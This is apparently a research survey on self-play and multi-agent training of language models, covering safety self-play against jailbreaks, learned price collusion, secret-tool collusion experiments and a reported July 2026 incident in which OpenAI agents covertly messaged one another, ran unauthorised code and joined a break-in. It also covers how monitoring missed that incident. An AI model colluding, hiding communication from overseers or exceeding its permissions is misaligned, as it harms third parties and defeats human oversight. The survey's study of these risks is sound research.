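Training against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, raised a model's win rate from zero to 62.5 per cent but improved its reasoning less than self-play did. Liu, Yu and colleagues think the model had learned to exploit that opponent's habits. In self-play, the model won 51 to 52 per cent of games against a slightly earlier version of itself throughout training.

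Self-play made AlphaZero exceptional at games, but not these models. Across six different games, the 4-billion-parameter model had a 59.5 per cent win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash after self-play, compared with 57.6 per cent for an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the method's results by having a language model invent new games. The model fills in the rules, while fixed code handles the rewards and hides each player's private information. A model from a different family then writes its own version of the game from the same description, and the researchers reject the game if the two programs ever give different results. This check is a sensible precaution against reward hacking, because an error in the rules could reward the wrong moves. The process produced 26 new games, and the researchers expanded these and the three SPIRAL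 games into 336 variants.

Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate Qwen3-32B playing these games against itself raised its average score on 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. The smaller model's own self-play then raised the average to 64.9, so imitation accounted for about 88 per cent of the total gain. On the three other models tested, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

Part of the difficulty is that a model rarely plays any one of 336 variants, so a separate running average for each is unreliable. Li and colleagues combined the results of the same game in the current batch with a prediction based on all the games, weighting the two equally in their main runs. If a player's other four attempts at a game averaged 0.5 and the prediction was 0.1, the expected return would be 0.3, and a win would have an advantage of 0.7 before adjusting for the position on the board. With SPIRAL's method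 on the same games, self-play raised the score by only 0.2 points.

Adding more kinds of games helped more than adding more recorded games. Increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23, while keeping the number of recorded games fixed, raised the average score after imitation from 59.1 to 63.5. With all 29 families, going beyond about 1,000 recorded games made little difference. Mistral-Nemo, however, did 5.8 points better after imitating the larger model's answers to ordinary reasoning problems than after imitating recorded games.

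A model can also set its own problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model writes short programming tasks and then tries to solve them, while a Python interpreter checks the answers. Some tasks give a program and an input and ask for the output. Others ask for an input that would produce a given output, or for a program that fits several examples. If the model solves a task in a fraction $s$ of its attempts, it earns

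$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

for having set it. With eight attempts, a task solved once earns 0.875 and a task solved four times earns 0.5, while an impossible task earns nothing. The model therefore looks for problems at the edge of its ability, much as self-play provides opponents at the right level.

Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's score on a combined measure of coding and mathematics rose from 40.2 to 50.4 without any human-written problems in this stage. Most of the gain was in mathematics, which the model had not practised. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Zhao and colleagues also report that a Llama model occasionally wrote worrying chains of thought during this training, and they call for more attention to safety. No person chooses the problems in this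 method, so developers have less control over what the model practises.

Self-play carries over to language models as a training method, but so far mainly as a source of suitably difficult practice. AlphaZero needed self-play because it had nothing else to learn from. Language models can learn from human text, larger models and automatically checked problems, so self-play adds less to their training.

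### Attackers and defenders

Safety training has an actual opponent, someone who writes prompts to get harmful answers from a model. Developers usually collect successful attacks, train the model to resist them, then look for more. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turned this into self-play, with one model as both attacker and defender.

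The attacker receives a request and rewrites it. Half of the requests are harmful, and the attacker tries to disguise them. The rest are innocent, and it tries to make them look suspicious. The defender answers, and a separate model judges the result. The attacker scores if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses an innocent request. Each side can reason privately before it writes.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that the defender is safe if the two sides reach a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short. Let $r(y)$ be the judge's average score for the defender's answer to prompt $y$, where harmful answers score below zero and a plain refusal scores exactly zero. The defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one. If $v$ is the average score at equilibrium, then for every prompt

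$$r(y) \;\ge\; v \;\ge\; 0$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the attacker would otherwise switch to prompt $y$ and do better. The right-hand one holds because the defender could always refuse and get zero.

The proof is correct but gives little assurance about a real model. It defines safety by the judge's verdict, so a harmful answer that fools the judge counts as safe. It also assumes that the attacker will find a better prompt whenever one exists. Similar theory supports KataGo's self-play, yet Wang and colleagues found a strategy that beat KataGo almost every time.

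Self-play reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-14B from 74.2 to 37.2 per cent on a set of disguised harmful requests. The rate was 50.5 per cent for a defender that trained on a fixed set of attacks, with the same additional training to keep its answers useful. For Llama-3.1-8B, self-play reduced the rate from 67.5 to 21.4 per cent.

Self-play also produced more varied attacks. When the defender stayed fixed, 86.3 per cent of the attacker's prompts used a single tactic, but no tactic made up more than 30 per cent once the defender kept learning. Like DeepMind's exploiters, the attacker had to find new tactics because the old ones stopped working.

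The trained models were much less secure against X-Teaming, an automated attack in which one model plans a conversation over several messages and another carries it out. The attack succeeded against the three Qwen models 76 to 88 per cent of the time before training and 62 to 80 per cent afterwards. The models had trained only on single prompts, so this resembles the Go result, in which programs became resistant mainly to attacks like those they had trained against.

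A closer equivalent of the Go test would be to freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it with RL. Liu, Jiang and colleagues cite one project that uses population-based training against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Population-based training is closer to AlphaStar's league than a single model playing both sides is. They also cite AdvGame and WaltzRL, two systems developed at about the same time that train several models together for safety.

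The warning from Go may apply less to language models. If self-play caused KataGo's blind spot, a model that learned mainly from human text might not share it, and might detect that a request is strange. Companies can also monitor their models and update them after an attack, while the KataGo in these experiments stayed frozen.

High average performance, and success against every known attack, are weak evidence that a determined attacker will fail. This warning doesn't depend entirely on self-play. Tseng and colleagues point out that image classifiers and language models also fail badly on inputs designed to defeat them. Go should be easier to defend, because an attacker can only place stones or pass, while someone attacking a language model can write almost anything. The warning therefore carries over to language models better than the training method does.

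### When the other player is not an enemy

The theory behind self-play applies to two-player zero-sum games. In such a game, a player using an equilibrium strategy gets at least the game's value on average, whoever the opponent is. Any pair of equilibrium strategies also gives the same average result, so it doesn't matter if the two sides learned different ones.

Negotiation has no such guarantee. Suppose a buyer and a seller each claim a share of 10 units at the same moment, and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than 10. Any pair of claims that adds up to exactly 10 is an equilibrium. One company's self-play might settle on 7 for the buyer and 3 for the seller, while another's settles on the reverse. Each system does well with its own copies. But if the first company's buyer meets the second company's seller, both claim 7 and get nothing.

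Playing it safe doesn't help either, because the other side could claim all 10, so the most a player can guarantee itself is zero. Adding players also removes the guarantee, even in a zero-sum game, because two players can team up against a third.

SPIRAL and GameSmith include negotiation games but score them as zero-sum. Suppose the player with the larger gain wins, and a trade would make one player 5 units better off and the other 3. Both sides would accept this trade in business, but in the game the player who gains 3 should refuse it because accepting means losing. This training may improve a model's arithmetic, but it could teach poor habits for real negotiations.

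Helping a user is even further from a zero-sum game, since the user normally wants the assistant to succeed. The safety proof allows for a defender that is perfectly safe but useless. If the attacker always sends a request for which no answer scores better than a refusal, and the defender refuses everything, neither can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium. Liu, Jiang and colleagues included innocent requests to prevent this. Another safety method, which they tested for comparison, cut the share of harmless questions that Llama answered from 92.4 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

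*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in training a helpful assistant through a contest. One copy of a small Llama model wrote instructions, and another tried to follow them. The writer received a higher reward when the follower did badly. In some runs, the contest eventually degenerated into what the paper calls "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the follower began answering most requests in Python, whether or not the user would want code, because those answers scored well.

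Kuba and colleagues fixed this by having the original model rate the quality of each exchange and adding that rating to both players' rewards. If the follower's average score on an instruction is $V$ and the average quality rating is $Q$, the follower gets $V + Q$ and the writer gets $-V + Q$. The two rewards add up to $2Q$ instead of zero, so the game becomes partly cooperative, and both players gain from a clear instruction and a useful answer. With this change, they could continue training for as long as they liked. The model beat its starting version in 40.6 per cent of comparisons, compared with 40.9 per cent for a model trained with ordinary RL on human-written instructions. A model compared with itself would win about a third, because the comparison allows ties. The result now depended on how well the original model judged what a user would find helpful.

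## Unplanned communication and collusion between trained agents

When agents share a reward, each one gains if the others have its information. Reinforcement learning can then turn any action that another agent can observe into a signal, even if nobody designed a language for the agents.

### Signals that training invents

A well-known demonstration uses a riddle in which a warden picks one prisoner at random each day to visit a room with a light, which the prisoner can switch on or off. The prisoners win if one of them correctly announces that everyone has visited, and lose if the announcement is wrong. Three prisoners can win with a simple code. The first visitor leaves the light off, the second new visitor turns it on to show that two prisoners have visited, and the third new visitor sees that it is on and makes the announcement.

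Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks on this riddle without giving them a code. At first the light carries no information, because the agents switch it at random. But if one agent happens to switch it on slightly more often in some circumstances, another can get more reward by reacting to it, which in turn rewards the first for being consistent. The agents learned to play the three-prisoner version as well as possible. With four prisoners, agents that had separate networks and learned purely by trial and error did no better than agents that could not communicate.

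Language models start with English, so they don't have to invent a code, but training can still pull them away from it. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained networks on about 5,800 written negotiations between people over books, hats and balls, then used RL to get better deals. When both agents kept learning, their wording drifted away from human language because the reward depended only on the deal. The researchers prevented this by freezing one agent. The trained agents also sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so they could concede it later.

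### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Agents with separate rewards can also learn to coordinate, which isn't always desirable. A method that teaches agents to respond to restraint with restraint would help two companies share a database, but it would also help two shops keep their prices up at their customers' expense.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied simulated sellers that set prices repeatedly using *Q-learning*. This method stores an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the long-run reward from each action in each situation. After a seller charges price $a$ in situation $s$, earns profit $r$ and arrives in situation $s'$, it updates the estimate:

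$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

If a seller's input includes the last round's prices, it can learn to respond to a rival's price cut with a cut of its own. Suppose two sellers earn 10 each per round at a high price. A seller that undercuts earns 16 once, then 4 in each of the next three rounds while the other retaliates. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$, undercutting is worth about 26.8 over the four rounds, while keeping the price high is worth about 37.1.

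Without communicating, the sellers consistently learned to charge more than they would have under competition. Calvano's team found that the sellers punished price cuts for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices. Nobody had programmed this strategy or told the sellers to collude.

Later work makes this collusion look less automatic. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, including each with itself, in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. The clearest exception was UCB, which kept prices close to the ceiling when it played itself. PPO, the algorithm that trained OpenAI Five, moved towards competitive prices against itself, even when the sellers' products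 differed, as they did in the earlier Q-learning research.

By contrast, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that newer algorithms with neural networks learned collusive strategies faster than Q-learning, although only in a subset of runs. Learned collusion is therefore possible, but it depends heavily on the algorithm and the market. The PPO result is more relevant to language models, since they also learn by policy gradient, and it fits the small models that became greedy when they trained alongside each other.

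### Language models that need no practice

Language models can reach high prices without any of this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two simulated companies a language model and told the models, in everyday terms, to maximise long-run profit. After each round, each model saw both prices and its own sales. The models could not talk to each other, and nobody told them how demand worked, that the rival was also a machine, or that they should avoid a price war.

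The models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and a small change in the wording of their instructions had a large effect on profits. One version ended by repeating that long-run profit mattered, and another mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. Both produced high prices, but the first brought profits close to those of a monopoly. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), which discusses these experiments, notes that models given the first version already understood that lower prices could increase sales, so the wording seems to have changed their focus rather than their knowledge.

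Fish and her coauthors also found that the models' written reasoning influenced their prices. They rewound a simulation and replaced a model's reasoning with a passage, taken from another run, that recommended avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices. In an updated version of the paper, the main results also held for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort.

No weights changed in these experiments, so the models' tendency to collude was there beforehand. Fish and colleagues say it is still an open question what in training causes it. Pretraining is a plausible source. They cite a survey of human managers in which those with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, and a model trained on a lot of competent business advice may have learned to favour the same approach. But the models had also been through post-training, and the experiments can't separate the effects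 of the two. Running the same market with a base model and with checkpoints from its RL run would help to distinguish them.

Other follow-ups show how much depends on the set-up:

- **The model.** *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) finds that models differ widely in how readily they collude. Mixing them helped less than one might hope, because only a market in which every firm used a different model was significantly less collusive than the average market with a single model.
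- **Patience.** *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that prices rose by 22 per cent with DeepSeek-R1 and 57 per cent with GPT-5-mini when both sellers valued future profits highly. Short-sighted agents produced price drops instead.
- **The interface.** Bichler and colleagues found that models kept prices high when they chose a single price every round and saw the full record of past prices. When they instead received a summary and set a range of prices with probabilities every 25 rounds, copies of the same agent drifted towards competitive prices.

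If the sellers can talk, they may agree on a price. The forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes an auction simulation in which models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels. One wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". The instructions made profit the only goal and did not mention collusion.

Optimisation can strengthen models' existing tendency to collude. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automatic process repeatedly revised the sellers' instructions without changing their weights. Before these revisions, the sellers colluded on average, but their prices were unstable. With the revised instructions, prices were steadier, profits were more evenly divided, and the behaviour carried over to new markets. The revisions added tactics such as keeping discounts stable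 and avoiding ties. A company that only wanted better-performing agents could produce the same result by accident.

### Accepting an unfair advantage

An agent may also collude because someone offers it the means. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered language models a secret tool during four-player games, either a private channel to one other player or a set of private hints. They told the models that using the tool would be unfair to everyone else. The models could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also accepted.

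Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused them, but often accepted them when the offer did not mention unfairness. The table gives acceptance rates for the private channel, in per cent.

| Model | Offer says it is unfair | Neutral wording | Offer raises ethical concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
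| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 100 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 100 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the openly unfair offer but accepted the neutrally worded one, which is the wording an attacker would choose.

The researchers let four small open models keep playing with the tools. In one game, Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and lie about what they are, and the next player can challenge them. Allies who could talk privately challenged about 31 per cent of other players' claims, down from 98 per cent. Their average score per game tripled. Nearly three-quarters of their messages contained promises not to challenge each other.

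Liar's Bar rewards deception, and the baseline offer came from the game's designer, so a model could reasonably take a secret alliance as part of the game. This weakens the evidence somewhat. When the offer no longer mentioned the designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the private channel fell to 52 per cent, though most of the other models that had accepted it still did. Without the instructions to win, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14 per cent of the time, while all eight open models behaved as before.

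This experiment also involved no training. It measures how a finished model responds to an offer, and the large effect of wording suggests that many models have no settled policy about secret alliances.

### Private channels in a cooperative team

Markets and bluffing games give agents a reason to work against others. In *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the agents were on the same side. In one task, for instance, they divided software jobs among themselves and tried to maximise the team's total score. The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, did not suggest that they collude, and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public channel. They tested 19 models this way.

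A judge model scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5, and the private channel raised the average score by 0.51. That is a small change on a scale where 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one message from the private-channel condition, an agent just claims a job and suggests its partner take a different one to avoid duplicating work.

The agents' choices changed less than their messages. Nakamura's team measured whether the pair came closer to their own best possible rewards than the other agents did. The average gain was 0.31, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so there was no reliable effect. Eleven of the 19 models showed some gain, but about half would do so by chance if the channel made no difference. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward, fifteen models gained an advantage, and the judge's score rose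 by at least one point for fifteen.

In a follow-up with more runs, GPT-4.1 mini did gain a significant advantage without any such instruction. Nakamura and colleagues chose the model because it showed a large effect in the first test, which makes a chance result more likely, and they present the finding as exploratory. For most models, then, a private channel alone does not produce harmful collusion in a cooperative team, at least on short tasks.

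### The July 2026 incident

In all these language-model experiments, researchers set up the opportunity to collude. OpenAI's agents found one themselves during the security test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 went on to take part in the attack.

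The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree, asking for help, offering expertise and dividing up the work. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances on their own task but could give the others useful information.

In a fraction of OpenAI's training tasks, a model can delegate work to other agents and talk to them. OpenAI discovered rare cases in which agents without these tools found ways to collaborate anyway, and it believes this behaviour "started due to generalization from multi-agent training". Serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and so did complex cheating.

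This is the best evidence so far that multi-agent training can give a language model a habit its developers did not want. An agent's willingness to sacrifice its own task supports this explanation, because an agent that RL had rewarded only for its own success would have no reason to help strangers, while one trained in teams might.

OpenAI believes this explanation, but the independent investigators did not check it. A rising rate shows that the behaviour spread during training, but not which part caused it. Communication could have spread because it helped agents earn reward on individual tasks. The human prior may also have contributed, since people write a great deal about teamwork, and Wijk and colleagues describe the agents as generally inclined to help their "peers". OpenAI could test its explanation by repeating a smaller training run without the multi-agent tasks and counting how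 often agents still tried to communicate.

The incident also shows how different these agents are from the older ones. The prisoners' light had meaning only within one riddle, and OpenAI Five's heroes cooperated in one game for a shared reward. The agents in July had many different tasks and no agreed code, yet they could work together within hours because they all wrote English, which no game agent could have done. Someone relying on the older research would have been right to think that training agents together can produce unplanned coordination, but would have expected something much narrower.

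Human language also let the agents object. Some read the messages and declined to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Others argued against particular tactics or tried to stop the transfer of private data. These agents were a minority, and more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active while the attack was growing soon joined it. Messages could also overcome reluctance. One agent that had hesitated to run unauthorised code ran it after another posted "GO". OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust such instructions.

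People could read all of this afterwards, but nobody read it closely enough at the time. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, but OpenAI was not monitoring that evaluation. One internal team had noticed an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was.

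Such monitoring depends on agents still writing in language people understand. The negotiators in *Deal or No Deal?* drifted away from English when both agents kept learning. OpenAI's agents had far more reinforcement learning, and their messages were clipped and heavily abbreviated, but the investigators could still sort the messages by purpose and follow who was giving work to whom.

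## Which research in simulated multi-agent worlds is still worth doing

Much of the older multi-agent research asked how agents with no language come to cooperate, compete or signal, but language models start with English. Three questions help to decide whether a project of that kind still matters for the safety of current systems:

1. Could researchers run the same study directly on language models?
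2. Does the result still hold when a language model takes the place of a small network?
3. Do small networks allow a degree of control, scale or repetition that would cost too much with language models?

Some of the most useful recent work puts language models in simple grid worlds originally built for small networks.

### Small agents as a first trial for learning methods

Advantage Alignment is the best argument for trying learning methods on small agents first, because it went from small networks to language models within about a year. Its central idea carried over, though the method needed changes and still fails in some runs.

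Researchers can also now train small agents very quickly. Older set-ups ran the simulated world on a CPU and the network on a GPU, and lost time copying data between the two. JAX, a numerical computing library from Google, lets researchers write a world in Python and run thousands of copies of it on the same GPU as the network. Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *JaxMARL*, rebuilt many common multi-agent worlds and algorithms this way. A single training run became about 14 times faster, and running many at once on one chip increased the speedup much further. On a simple task with moving particles, they finished 1,024 runs in 198 seconds, while an older library took an hour and ten minutes to finish one.

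*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) did the same for nine social dilemmas. A billion steps of Coins, one of the simpler ones, takes less than three hours on a machine with one GPU. The earlier version takes about 150 or 1,300 hours on the same hardware, depending on the training library. All of the gain comes from running copies in parallel. A single copy of Coins is six times slower in JAX than in the original, but 4,096 copies together run 3.4 million steps a second.

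Repetition on this scale matters because the results of training many agents together vary so much from run to run. If two of eight runs fail, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 65 per cent, but if 256 of 1,024 fail, it is probably between 22 and 28 per cent. With small networks, researchers can do enough runs to find out which of two methods fails less often, which they can rarely afford to do with language models.

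Guo, Shi and colleagues, for example, blended each agent's own reward with the other agents' rewards, much like the "team spirit" setting in OpenAI Five. They compared five levels of sharing in every world.

The table shows the average return in five of the worlds. Each column gives the weight an agent puts on another agent's reward, as a fraction of the weight it puts on its own. At 0 every agent is selfish, and at 1 they share everything equally.

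| World | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

The right amount of reward sharing depends on the world. Agents need little of it in Coop Mining, but in Gift Refinement they do worse with anything less than full sharing. In Clean Up, they do much worse with full sharing than with half. Guo, Shi and colleagues suggest that when everyone gets the same reward, an agent can't easily tell which of its own actions helped and can benefit from others' work. OpenAI's engineers started with a low team spirit setting for a similar reason.

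A company that trains teams of language models has to make the same choice, and sweeping five settings across nine worlds would be expensive. The numbers probably won't transfer, since a language model, unlike a small network, can reason about which action helped. But the sweep suggests which settings to try first and gives a reason not to assume that full sharing is best.

### Partners the agents have never met

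An agent that does well with its training partners may do badly with anyone else. Self-play hides this problem because the training partners are copies of the agent.

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. It doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes, or most of the traffic. The cars have to work in both cases, and traffic as a whole has to work if everyone buys one.

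Melting Pot, their set of tests, keeps the world familiar and changes the company. Developers may train their agents in a world, called the *substrate*, for as long as they like. The test then puts those agents in the same world with a *background population*, agents that the researchers trained separately and never released for training. Learning stops during the test. The 2021 version had more than 80 of these combinations, with between two and sixteen players, and ran them in three modes:

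- In *resident* mode, the agents under test are the majority, and a few strangers join them.
- In *visitor* mode, they are the minority and may have to pick up the habits of the others.
- In *universalisation* mode, every player is a copy of the same agent.

Small-network agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped worse with unfamiliar agents than those trained to maximise their own. Piche and colleagues later found the same weakness in language models, when agents trained on summed payoffs did very badly against a greedy one. In this case, the result from small networks carried over to language models.

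The main Melting Pot score is the average reward of the agents under test, so a group can score very well by exploiting the unfamiliar agents in the background population. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest also measuring the effect on the background population's reward, to detect harm to others. For safety, this second measure is often more important.

### The Concordia contest

Researchers now use the held-out design with language models, largely unchanged. In the Concordia contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, agents took part in stories told in ordinary English. Merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, and villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. A game master program interpreted what each character tried to do and determined the outcome.

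*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a contest between 25 teams. All had to use the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, and competed only on the code around it, such as memory and prompts. The teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new ones.

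The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat a standard baseline called the rational agent. Scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by ten to twenty percentage points. Several teams reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios. The practice scores alone would have been misleading, which is good evidence for keeping the test scenarios secret.

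The scores are out of date. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, and it sometimes produced output unrelated to the task. The contest is therefore much better evidence for the method than for any claim about how well today's models cooperate.

It also shows how much the researchers' own interests have changed. Five of the ten people who wrote the first Melting Pot paper also co-wrote the contest paper, which says that language models have shifted the field's interest away from agents that learn to cooperate from scratch. Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, sponsored the contest.

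### Frontier models in Clean Up and Commons Harvest

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) put much stronger models into two of Melting Pot's worlds. Three of its four authors had worked on SocialJax, which trained small networks in those worlds.

In Clean Up, apples grow only while a shared river is clean, but cleaning earns nothing. In Commons Harvest, a picked apple grows back only if other apples are still hanging nearby. The new versions add hidden rules, so a model can't rely on what it has read about the originals. To clean the river, for example, an agent has to pick up two tools in the right order. Four kinds of tool give 16 ordered pairs, and the program assigns seven different cleaning effects to seven of them, which allows

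$$16\times15\times14\times13\times12\times11\times10 = 57{,}657{,}600$$

sets of rules.

Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps under the same rules. At each step, a model reads a description of what is near it, chooses an action, and may edit its notes. It can't talk to the others. Its weights never change, so it learns only through those notes and a record of what it has seen.

When all five agents were copies of one model, Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both worlds. But with nearly every model, fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on. One agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Teams of GPT-6 Sol cleaned less in later trials and earned less as a result. In the orchard, every team ate the last apple before the trial ended. Opus 5.5 kept apples growing back much longer than the others, until its agents concluded that "saving apples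 for regrowth rarely pays".

Guo, Fang and colleagues then put five different models in one team. In Clean Up, Opus 5.5 kept cleaning after two of the others had almost stopped, and its share of the work grew. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Opus 5.5 team. But Opus 5.5 earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. In the orchard, Opus 5.5 stopped holding back, and the mixed team stripped the trees as fast as the weaker teams had.

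The incentives that researchers had already measured in SocialJax with small networks, using little compute, were a fair guide to where the language models would fail. In the open orchard, a single greedy agent did severe damage, and an agent gained from holding back only if the others did too. In Clean Up, agents had an incentive to leave the cleaning to others once enough of them were doing it.

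One reason for caution is that the main results come from three sets of rules per world, and these rules differ from SocialJax's. Another is that the instructions told every agent that only the apples it ate itself would count. A model that left the cleaning to others was therefore following instructions, and Opus 5.5 arguably departed from them by being generous. Another run with instructions to help the whole group would show how much of the free-riding comes from the prompt.

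Testing one model in one world takes up to 30,000 calls. That is practical for a benchmark but makes it hard to vary the number of agents, the payoffs and the instructions all at once. It therefore makes sense to map the incentives with small networks and use language models for the cases that look most informative.

### Coordinating with strangers and with people

Even agents with identical goals can fail to cooperate if they have learned different conventions. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on a limited number of hints. Agents that train together learn to give each hint extra meaning. If one team uses "this card is red" to mean "play it" and another uses it to mean "keep it", a mixed pair will lose.

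In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called *other-play*. Suppose two players each choose one of ten levers and get paid only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1, and the tenth pays 0.9. Two agents that train together will settle on one of the nine and earn 1 every time. But another pair will probably settle on a different one, so agents from separate pairs will match only about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. The tenth lever is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only one that stands out.

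Other-play leads agents to that choice by shuffling the labels during training. Ordinary self-play looks for policies that maximise the joint reward $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. Other-play maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\bigl[\,J(\pi_1,\ \phi(\pi_2))\,\bigr]$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged, such as swapping two of the levers that pay 1. A habit like "always the third lever" now fails most of the time, while the tenth lever still works.

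Small networks do struggle to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. In the thesis proposal *Multi-Agent Language Models*, Vaithilingam Sudhakar (2024) points out that Hanabi agents trained with different learning algorithms play badly together, and that agents trained for two players can't join a three-player game. Sudhakar proposes building on language models, hoping that their general knowledge will help them adapt to a new partner after a few examples.

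Language models from different companies share English and many human conventions, which may remove much of the reason for using small networks to study coordination between separately trained agents. Researchers can pair two language models directly instead. It is still worth studying the choices that language doesn't settle, such as whether a buyer and a seller expect to split ten units seven to three or three to seven. Other-play is still useful as a quick check on these choices. If two models stop agreeing when researchers shuffle the labels or the order of the options, their agreement depended on how the options happened to be presented.

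Working with people is harder to simulate. Researchers often use Overcooked, a game about sharing a kitchen, to test how well an agent works alongside a person, and training an agent for it takes about a minute in JaxMARL. But an agent that scores well with simulated partners may still work badly with people. *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (Sharma, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and AI agents behave in a multiplayer game. People varied much more than the agents in how readily they fought or fled and in how much they explored. The agents also mostly acted alone, whereas people often teamed up or competed. For an assistant that millions of people use, there is no good substitute for studying it with its users.

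### Populations over many generations

Some harms may appear only after a long time. If companies keep the agents that earn the most and replace the rest, a trait can spread without anyone training for it. Suppose 1 per cent of agents are greedy, and each generation they leave 10 per cent more copies than the others. After five generations they make up 1.6 per cent of the population, a change that a short experiment would probably miss, but after 49 they are the majority.

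Small networks and simple programs have a clear advantage for simulating large populations over many generations. A population of 1,000 agents that each make 1,000 decisions in each of 1,000 generations makes a billion decisions. That is about the number of steps SocialJax runs in three hours in Coins, and more than 30,000 times the number of model calls needed to test one language model in one OpenSocialJax world.

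Simulations with language-model characters are more realistic. Concordia's characters can bargain, gossip and break promises without a researcher having to program these behaviors. In GovSim, another simulation that Guo, Fang and colleagues cite, societies of language-model agents often use up a shared resource. But such simulations are slow, and when a simulated society collapses, it can be hard to tell whether the cause was the incentives, the wording of the prompts or a weak model. Smith and colleagues attribute many failures in the Concordia contest, including characters losing track of their goals, to limits of the underlying model.

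The two approaches work better together. Huynh and colleagues combined them by feeding the measured behaviour of real models into a simulated population. The long simulation takes little compute, and its starting behaviour comes from systems people use. But it assumes that a model will behave in generation 40 as it did in the first. In OpenSocialJax, several models changed their behaviour within five trials, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. Researchers would need to remeasure the real models from time to time in the conditions that the simulation predicts.

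### Teaching agents whom to trust

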